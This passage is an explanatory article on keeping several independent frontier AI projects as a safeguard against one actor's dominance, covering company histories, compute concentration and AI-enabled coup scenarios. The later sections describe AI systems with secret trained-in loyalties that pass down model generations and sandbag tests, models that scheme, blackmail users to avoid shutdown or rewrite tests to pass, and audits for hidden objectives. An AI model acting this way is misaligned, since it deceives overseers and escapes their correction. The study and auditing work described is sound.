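# Keeping several independent frontier AI projects as a safeguard against domination by one

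## What is meant by keeping several independent frontier AI projects?

A handful of organisations, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google, are *frontier projects*, meaning that they can train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best capability of the day. Some researchers and several founders of these companies fear that whoever gets far enough ahead could use AI to dominate everyone else. One proposed safeguard is to keep several frontier projects at roughly the same level of capability, with none needing another's permission to act. *Pluralism* means both this condition and the policy of maintaining it.

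Pluralism is meant to guard against *single-actor dominance*, in which one company, state or small group has AI so far ahead of everyone else's that nobody can check that actor's power. If one firm's AI could break into any ministry's computers and every other AI on the market was too weak to notice, the police and the army would depend on that firm's goodwill.

### The causal claim

Advocates of pluralism claim that keeping several projects close in capability prevents any of them from gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all opposition, and so from taking power with AI that nobody else can match. A country would hold such an advantage if it alone had nuclear weapons and could destroy every rival programme before any of them produced a bomb.

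Keeping several independent projects is supposed to let others defend themselves with AI comparable to an attacker's. Suppose the head of one AI company uses its AI to try to break into government networks. If a second company sells AI of about the same strength, the government can use it to find and patch the same flaws. The government can also use the second company's AI to inspect the first company's products for a *secret loyalty*, a hidden, trained-in disposition to serve a particular person or group. For example, an AI has a secret loyalty if it runs a ministry's payments correctly for years but would obey its maker's chief executive in a crisis. Someone who wants to seize power may never try if they expect such defences.

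The claim covers only power that someone takes by means of superior AI. It doesn't cover an ordinary military coup or a conspiracy between two developers. It also depends on what "stay close" means. A *lead* is the distance between the best project and the next, measured either in calendar time (how long the runner-up needs to reach the point where the leader is today) or in capability (how much more the leader's AI can do). The two measures diverge during *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. If two projects are two months apart when AI speeds up research tenfold at both, the runner-up is still two months behind, but those two months now contain as much progress as twenty months did before.

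### Number, gap and independence

People who discuss "more competition" in AI often conflate the number of projects, the size of the gap between them and their independence from one another. Having many projects can still offer little protection against domination by one if that project is far ahead or the projects are not independent.

Two level projects protect better against domination than five projects of which one is far ahead. Suppose one of five projects is two years ahead of the other four, and assume for illustration that the length of the tasks an AI can finish doubles every six months. Two years is four doublings, so if the rivals' AI can finish tasks that take a skilled person one day, the leader's can finish tasks that take sixteen. If the leader uses its AI for an attack that takes sixteen days of expert work to devise, a government that hires all four other companies gets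 more AI help, but still only with one-day tasks. If there are instead two level projects and one attacks, the government can hire the other, whose AI can follow the attack from beginning to end.

The example is a little unfair to the laggards. Four companies may own more computers between them than the leader does, and many copies of a weaker AI will catch some things. Nor is two a comfortable number, since a single merger turns it into one. Such mergers are not fanciful. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI, according to testimony by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, described. Extra projects are insurance against losses of that sort. They add much less to the defence while they trail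 far behind. (The leading developers have lately stood months apart, not years.)

*Independence* is how far a project can act without the consent of its rivals, its owners, its suppliers or one government. It is a matter of degree and can be hard to judge, as Anthropic shows. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said that Anthropic buys computing power from Google, with which it competes. The interviewer listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its biggest backers and asked who was really in charge. Amodei answered that he had continued to argue for limits on chip exports to China although some of the chipmakers disagreed. That is decent evidence that Anthropic can speak against its backers' interests. It is weaker evidence of how independent Anthropic would be in a crisis, which would depend on whether a supplier could switch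 off its computers. If one supplier could do that to two equally advanced projects at once, having both would check that supplier little more than having one.

Governments can also remove independence. In a *centralised project*, only one organisation in a country or alliance may train frontier models. The United States would have such a project if it merged its AI companies into a national laboratory and banned competitors. If China did the same, the two projects would be independent of each other, but neither country would have a second one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on decentralised AI, places such a world on a spectrum between "unipolar" and "multipolar" futures. For an American worried about domination by the American government, it would be little different from a unipolar world.

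Publishing a model gives its users a narrower kind of independence. *Open weights* are model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, published for anyone to download and run. A university that has downloaded them can keep using the model even if its developer goes bankrupt or turns hostile. But having a copy does not give the university the means to train future models, so open weights increase the number of AI users faster than the number of frontier projects.

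### From the singleton to OpenAI

The worry about a single dominant actor predates all of these companies except Google. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defined a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can fend off every threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The concept is broader than single-actor dominance, because a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all count. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He considered a decisive lead in AI one plausible route, since the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

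Bostrom gave arguments both for and against a singleton. In a world of many states, if one goes bad, other countries can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and its reformers have better examples to copy. None of these remedies works inside a bad singleton, which surveillance and other technologies might make permanent. But a singleton could end arms races. Bostrom added that one set up early enough could also prevent what pluralists fear, a small group gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it against everyone else. The case for a single governed project starts from this last argument.

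Ten years later the same fear helped to start OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Altman, Sutskever, the programmer Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Many of their emails became public through a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit purpose. A court dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*).

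The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contain two ideas that the founders did not always keep separate, which were to beat Google and to ensure that no single project won. Google owned DeepMind, then the strongest AI laboratory. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he called "the distributed version of the future" the one that seemed safest. In February 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The following month Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker that comes close to the modern claim. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

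The first idea came up repeatedly as costs rose. In July 2017, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The list included a plan to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new chip that would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". OpenAI was now planning for a lead of its own, although its founders had meant it as a counterweight.

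That made control of OpenAI itself a pressing matter. In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman refused. In a letter that OpenAI (2024) later published, they wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one, and told Musk that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". They had recognised that a rival to a feared company could come to pose the same danger. Musk broke off the talks the same day and left OpenAI in February 2018. OpenAI released the letter during a lawsuit, with a commentary that favours its own side, but the wording dates from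 2017.

### Anthropic and xAI

Some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust it. Dario Amodei, who led its research, left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. In the Bloomberg interview he said that he left because he could not trust the people in charge, and that disagreements over safety would not have been enough to make him go. He described the split as "you go off and do your thing, they go off and do their thing". Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, whose account appears in To Vima, interviewed current and former employees of both companies and found more mixed motives, including long quarrels over power and credit as well as concern about safety. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market companies", which sell products, with "public-good companies", which study the dangers of AI. He put the ideal mix at three-quarters public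 good.

In a 2023 message quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk wrote that OpenAI had begun as a "counterweight to Google" but was now "effectively controlled by Microsoft", its main investor. He had been concerned about OpenAI's independence since at least 2016, when Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million and some promotion of Microsoft's products. Musk insisted then that OpenAI must be free to leave at any time. In 2023 he proposed a "third option" beside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Space Daily reported, and in July he launched xAI. According to Fortune (2023), he said at the time that a "unipolar" future in which one company monopolised AI would be undesirable. Kyle Kosic, one of his first employees, who had come from OpenAI, said publicly that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolisation by a couple of entities". The National (2023), which reported Kosic's remark,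 also noted that Musk had signed a call that March for a six-month pause in some AI development, a period that had not ended when he announced xAI.

Each of these foundings added a check, since customers and governments gained another independent supplier. Each also added a competitor, with immediate effects. On the day OpenAI announced its founding, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people anywhere or it would "get whipped by Deepmind". Distrust of the existing developers is a good reason to want another one, but it also gives a founder who thinks the others are dangerous a reason to hurry, so that they don't build advanced AI first.

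### Three objections

Critics of pluralism therefore expect it to produce more *racing*, in which a project develops faster, or with less safety work, than it would without rivals. A company is racing if it cuts its safety tests from three months to three weeks because a competitor is about to launch. The opposite is *pacing*, deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, as when a company delays training a larger model until it can test its current one for deception. A company alone at the frontier can decide to pace itself, but a company with four rivals may lose its place unless they slow down too. Brockman recognized this problem in a January 2018 letter to Musk, which asked for a major expansion of OpenAI but also said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

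A second objection concerns *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A mild example is a programming assistant that makes a failing test pass by rewriting the test. A grave case would be a system that works to prevent its developers from correcting it, and every additional frontier project is another place where this could happen. Within a month of OpenAI's founding, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails raised a version of this objection, warning Musk that giving AI away might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever conceded in reply that if AI capabilities took off suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to success, and Musk agreed.

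The third objection is that leads compound, so rough equality between projects cannot last even if everyone wants it to. The record so far offers some evidence against this. In December 2018 Musk put the chance that OpenAI would remain relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI raised new money from investors, and four years later it released ChatGPT, which for a time had the fastest adoption of any app in history (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started in much the same way, by hiring researchers away from a developer that was already ahead. Once AI systems do most of the research, the leader's best researchers will be its own models, which a new rival cannot hire.

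## How many frontier projects are there now, and how independent are they?

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available AI models. xAI, which SpaceX took over in February, is behind them, as are Meta, Amazon and several Chinese developers. It is harder to tell how many of these projects are independent, because the leaders share suppliers and investors and operate under the same government.

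### How far behind the followers are

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, against 337 for Kimi and 323 for Ergo.

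Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. The next good release will cut it again, so any such figure depends on when the lag is measured.

The lag also varies with the skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index of capability. They do worse at hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported that gap for the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from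 six to ten through most of 2025. The hacking figures would matter more than the general ones to a government whose only alternative to a hostile leading project was an open-weight model.

We can convert a lag in months into a ratio of capability if we know how fast the leaders improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this using the length of tasks that models can finish. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models could finish doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If a closed model could finish a twelve-hour task, an open model could finish one of about seven hours. This is a real handicap, but it is far smaller than the sixteenfold gap in the earlier example of a company two years ahead. In the same data, open models were improving faster, doubling their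 task length every 3.9 months.

xAI and Meta are harder to place. Musk said in November that xAI's Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months (International Business Times UK, November 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*). A founder's admission that his product is behind deserves more weight than his forecast that the next one won't be. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, by Raschka's method, which reveals little about Meta's position now. For European developers, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months and found that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Their research ended in November 2025.

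### Why the real gaps may be larger

Public tests probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standardised tests of AI), found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the questions.

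A bigger problem is that benchmarks like these cover only models that outsiders can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

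A near-tie between Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models is weak evidence that the two companies are equally advanced, because nobody outside them can tell whether they hold new models back for equally long. If they do, the lag between their public releases is about right. But if the leader keeps each new model to itself for four months while the follower releases at once, a public lag of three months means a true lag of seven.

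Mills reported that staff at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. If the companies did stop, published benchmarks would no longer track the frontier. Governments would also lose part of the protection that having several frontier projects is supposed to give them, since they can't use a second company's best AI if that company doesn't sell it. Leads that outsiders can't see will matter more if AI speeds up research.

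### The effective number of projects

Economists can count competitors of unequal size by their *effective number*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The effective number is then about 3.3, meaning the market is about as concentrated as one with that many equal firms. If one firm had 96% and four others had 1% each, the effective number would be barely above 1.

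Revenue is a poor basis for applying this to AI because Google and Meta earn most of theirs from other things. Computing power is better, since every project needs it for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025 in the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
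|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The squares sum to 0.222, which gives an effective number of 4.5 out of a possible 5. By this measure, no American developer was close to dominating the others a year ago.

These figures rest on rough inputs. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count the computers on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The figures are also going out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the chip company Broadcom shipped enough of Google's in-house chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone to equal 2 million H100s,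 more than OpenAI's estimated total use nine months earlier. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Computing power also doesn't translate directly into capability. Meta had five-sixths as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic now leads and Meta does not. The more serious weakness here is that the formula treats the five developers as independent of one another.

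### Who could stop several projects at once?

A chip supplier can stop a project from growing, but the chips it has already delivered will keep running. Projects have some choice among chip designers. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so no single designer could easily hold back its growth. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A blockade of Taiwan would halt the growth of every American project within months.

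Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could act faster because they control machines that are already running. Epoch AI found that the five largest owners of AI computing power (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. As long as those lists don't overlap, no single cloud company can switch off both. But the separation is weakening. OpenAI signed a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, now rents computers to Anthropic and Google.

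Google's position is the most awkward because it runs one frontier project and supplies computing capacity to another, Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic also relies on cloud companies to sell its models, and their marketplaces supplied 11% of its revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that these companies might put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its business that would help them compete. Google would lose a very large customer if it cut Anthropic off, so an abrupt break is unlikely in normal times, but that loss might not deter Google in a struggle over who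 controls the most powerful AI.

The suppliers have less control than their ownership stakes suggest. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, while a trust elects most of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic is therefore well protected against a takeover by its investors but less so against its founders, who are among the people pluralism is meant to check.

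Several investors own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and holds roughly 5% of it, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Nvidia put $30 billion into the same funding round, as OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced, and had earlier committed $10 billion to Anthropic. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) put Microsoft's share of OpenAI at 27%, though that figure may predate this year's fundraising. Investors who own part of both companies have little reason to help one destroy the other, but they might welcome a merger or weaker competition, either of which would leave customers and governments with less choice.

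All five developers in the table are American, so for anyone who fears domination by the American government, the effective number is close to 1. That government has already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks in June 2026 (Lawfare, October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto...*). It may also become a part-owner. One reported proposal would give it a 5% stake in OpenAI (Deutscher, July 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

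Chinese developers are the main exception, but they have less computing power and revenue, and they depend on American consent for access to advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Many Chinese developers avoided limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, November 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business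 Times (November 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Washington could therefore slow Moonshot, which develops the best open-weight model, as well as American companies, but it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The projects also share training methods. Mills describes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as a main source of recent progress and a cause of models learning to cheat for a higher score. If two companies train their AI in the same way, both systems may have the same flaw, and a government that used one to inspect the other might miss it. Some followers may also rely on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They would lose that help if the leaders stopped releasing their best models.

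### Can the developers survive financially?

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and rapid growth. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. In the same quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares (Fortune, November 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*).

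The danger to Anthropic comes more from what it has promised to spend. The same Fortune report put its future commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand in late October, about a seventh of that sum. The rest has to come from future customers or investors, and some of the funding would be hardest to get when Anthropic needed it most. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its promised investment to revenue targets. The Broadcom notes in that title cover Anthropic's chip rent, and their interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash.

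Investors have become more nervous. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*). But they were still willing to buy AI shares, at least in a leading company. Anthropic listed on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers, according to Lichtenberg.

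A frontier developer in trouble would probably find a buyer before it shut down, and the effect on pluralism would depend on who bought it. SpaceX's takeover of xAI did not reduce the number of projects, although xAI is no longer a separate company. SpaceX has since bought the coding tool Cursor (DevOps.com, December 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...*). If Google bought Anthropic, the effective number in the table would fall from 4.5 to 3.1. If Amazon bought Anthropic, the number would not change, but one of the three leading projects would belong to a company that also owns part of another.

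## How could rival projects stop one of them from seizing power?

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, largely because a plotter there needs many soldiers to break the law, and each soldier expects the others to refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a plotter whose machines can fight, govern and do research would need few or no human helpers.

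Forethought describes three routes to an AI-enabled coup: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to superhuman capabilities. A capable rival project helps a lot against exclusive access, somewhat against secret loyalties, and very little against open obedience.

### AI that openly obeys one leader

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat buys robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey him. In the rush, the makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. Later he gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out. A president could do much the same in the civil service by replacing officials, who might refuse or leak, with AI that puts presidential instructions first.

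A rival developer can help a little before the purchase. If the makers publish the rules they train the robots to follow, the rival's engineers can point out the gap, and a worried legislature can insist on a different product. But the president can also drop a company that insists on the law in favour of one that doesn't. When the customer is the one who might seize power, competition may reward the most compliant seller. One of Forethought's remedies is to split command so that no individual can direct enough machines for a coup, which a country could do however many suppliers it has.

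### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty could pass through several generations of AI before reaching an army. The chief executive of an AI company could replace its engineers with AI that follows his instructions, then tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to its successor, until one passed the army's tests and flew its drones. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult to do unnoticed today, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk. The danger grows as AI takes over that work.

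A rival can interfere near the end of this chain. The army can have a second company's AI inspect the drones' software, and can set the two companies' systems to monitor each other in service, so that the plotter has to fool or subvert both. Forethought adds that buying drones from several manufacturers achieves little if they all use the same project's AI to design them, since that AI could plant the loyalty in every manufacturer's drones.

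Rivals can't reach the start of the chain, because companies don't normally let competitors inspect their internal models, training data or code. A secretly loyal model could also do badly on tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. The AI inspecting it may be secretly loyal to someone too. If the two systems had different masters, each would have a reason to expose the other, which would help, but neither would be serving the army.

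### Exclusive access to superhuman capabilities

Suppose one company automates AI research, and within months its AI is far better than anyone else's at hacking and weapons design. Its chief executive could hack the army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking control of others. He could also have robots build thousands of small drones in factories with no human workers who might raise the alarm. He wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

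An equally strong rival matters most in a case like Forethought's version of the drone plot, where the company has grown so dominant that it already owns a huge industrial base when the government tries to break it up. Such a rival would have taken some of the customers and investment that paid for the factories. The government could also use the rival's AI to work out what those factories could make and to design defences, but someone would still have to build the defences in time.

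Another scenario shows why the rival has to be as capable as the leader. Officers in an army can choose between several AI advisers, but most use the same one because it is the best. Plotters hack it and make it tell all of those officers at once that the coup has broad support and has all but succeeded. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, and this one succeeds that way. If half the officers had relied on a second, equally good adviser, they would have heard something different.

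Having several similarly capable projects does not prevent a few people within each company from keeping the strongest models to themselves. Executives may demand unrestricted models for their own use while staff and customers get weaker ones. Three such projects could then give three small groups extraordinary power, and everyone else would need at least one of them to be willing to help.

### Do rivals scrutinise one another?

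A rival can act against a plot only if somebody notices it. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competitors are well placed to notice because they have the technical expertise to recognise malpractice and an incentive to expose it.

The first big trial of this idea came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, after Anthropic had relaxed some of the safeguards. It checked whether the models followed their operator's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, and whether they resisted "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. It also measured how often they made up facts and how often they schemed, which roughly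 means deceiving people to achieve some goal.

The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's best at keeping to the operator's instructions but worse at resisting jailbreaks. In the test for made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. OpenAI's staff also read the models' written reasoning and found things they would have missed from scores alone. In one test, Opus 4 recognised a trick to extract a password, explained that it would not reveal the password, and then revealed it.

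Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery of users and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned and o3 behaved best. The other three were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

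Each company found faults in a leading competitor's products and told the public, as the argument for outside experts requires. But both had agreed to the exercise, and it covered only models that anyone could already pay to use. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. None of the published test categories was specifically about loyalty to a particular person.

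An attempt at a second round of testing failed. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had nearly reached a new agreement. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the contract would have been legally binding and neither company would have kept the other's data, but it would have excluded unreleased models. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a report that the companies dropped the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons.

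Ehsan suggests some plausible reasons a company might not let competitors test its model. A competitor would learn the model's weaknesses and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from the competitor would also be awkward in court if the company released the model anyway. Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from allowing such tests, but it could also make a warning effective, since a company can't easily ignore one that a judge may later read.

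Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Elon Musk proposed in July 2026 that the leading companies review one another's models before release and hold a call about safety every few weeks. This would go further than either the 2025 tests or the abandoned deal. In *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, a Chinese account of a talk Musk gave that September, 李 reported that he responded to the worry about imitation by proposing audits of the logs of what the testers did. Musk owns a developer that trails the leaders and would gain from an early look at their models, but that is no reason to dismiss the idea. However, someone plotting to seize power could avoid the review by using a model without releasing it.

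Rivals can also test released models without a special agreement, and some do. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute, describe frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In their earlier experiments, models from across the industry, including Anthropic's, blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Such testing needs little more than a customer account, but it covers only what customers can see. In the talk that 李 reported, Musk said that OpenAI had taken a week to realise that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A rival that couldn't see inside OpenAI would be unlikely to have noticed a less obvious misuse any sooner.

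### Could a rival find a hidden loyalty?

The most relevant experiment is a game that Anthropic ran among teams of researchers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of the automated graders that score AI during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams could examine its internal workings and training data as well as talk to it, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

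In cross-company testing so far, the rival has had limited access, like the losing team in the auditing game. In 2025, OpenAI had Claude's answers but not its weights or training data. The game was probably also easier than a real case, because the model's hidden objective affected many ordinary answers. A plotter would want a loyalty that shows only in a rare situation, such as when he sends a code word during a constitutional crisis. One game with four teams is also a small sample. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since published a similar model for others to practise on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

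Automated tools have the same difficulty with rare triggers. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that invents many scenarios and measures how often a model shows a given behaviour. The program reliably distinguished ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones, and its makers used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours. But the researcher has to specify the behaviour first. A researcher who tests whether a model favours its maker's chief executive in business advice will probably miss a model that obeys a retired general during a blackout.

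An inspector may also need AI as good as the suspect's. Forethought doubts that auditors with much weaker AI could find a sophisticated hidden loyalty, even if finding one is in principle no harder than inserting it. A rival project has AI that capable but no access to the suspect's systems. If a government inspector can get access but lacks the AI, the government could run the rival's AI inside the suspect company's own data centre and keep the results to itself. A much milder deal collapsed, which suggests that few companies would volunteer for this.

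### Defending with comparable AI

Defenders can use a rival's AI to patch their systems before they find a plot, although it won't find every flaw that an attacker's AI finds. Suppose a plotter has to seize ten types of weapon at once and knows one flaw in each, and there is a 90% chance that the defenders have fixed any given flaw. If the ten types run on different software, the chance that all ten flaws are still open is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all share the same software and the same flaw, the chance that it is still open is one in ten.

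The first figure is too optimistic, because two AI systems with similar training may overlook the same flaws. But the comparison still shows why Forethought worries about an army that has one project's AI design most of its weapons in a hurry, reusing the same code. A second project can look for flaws and write different software.

### Pressure to sell, and somewhere to go

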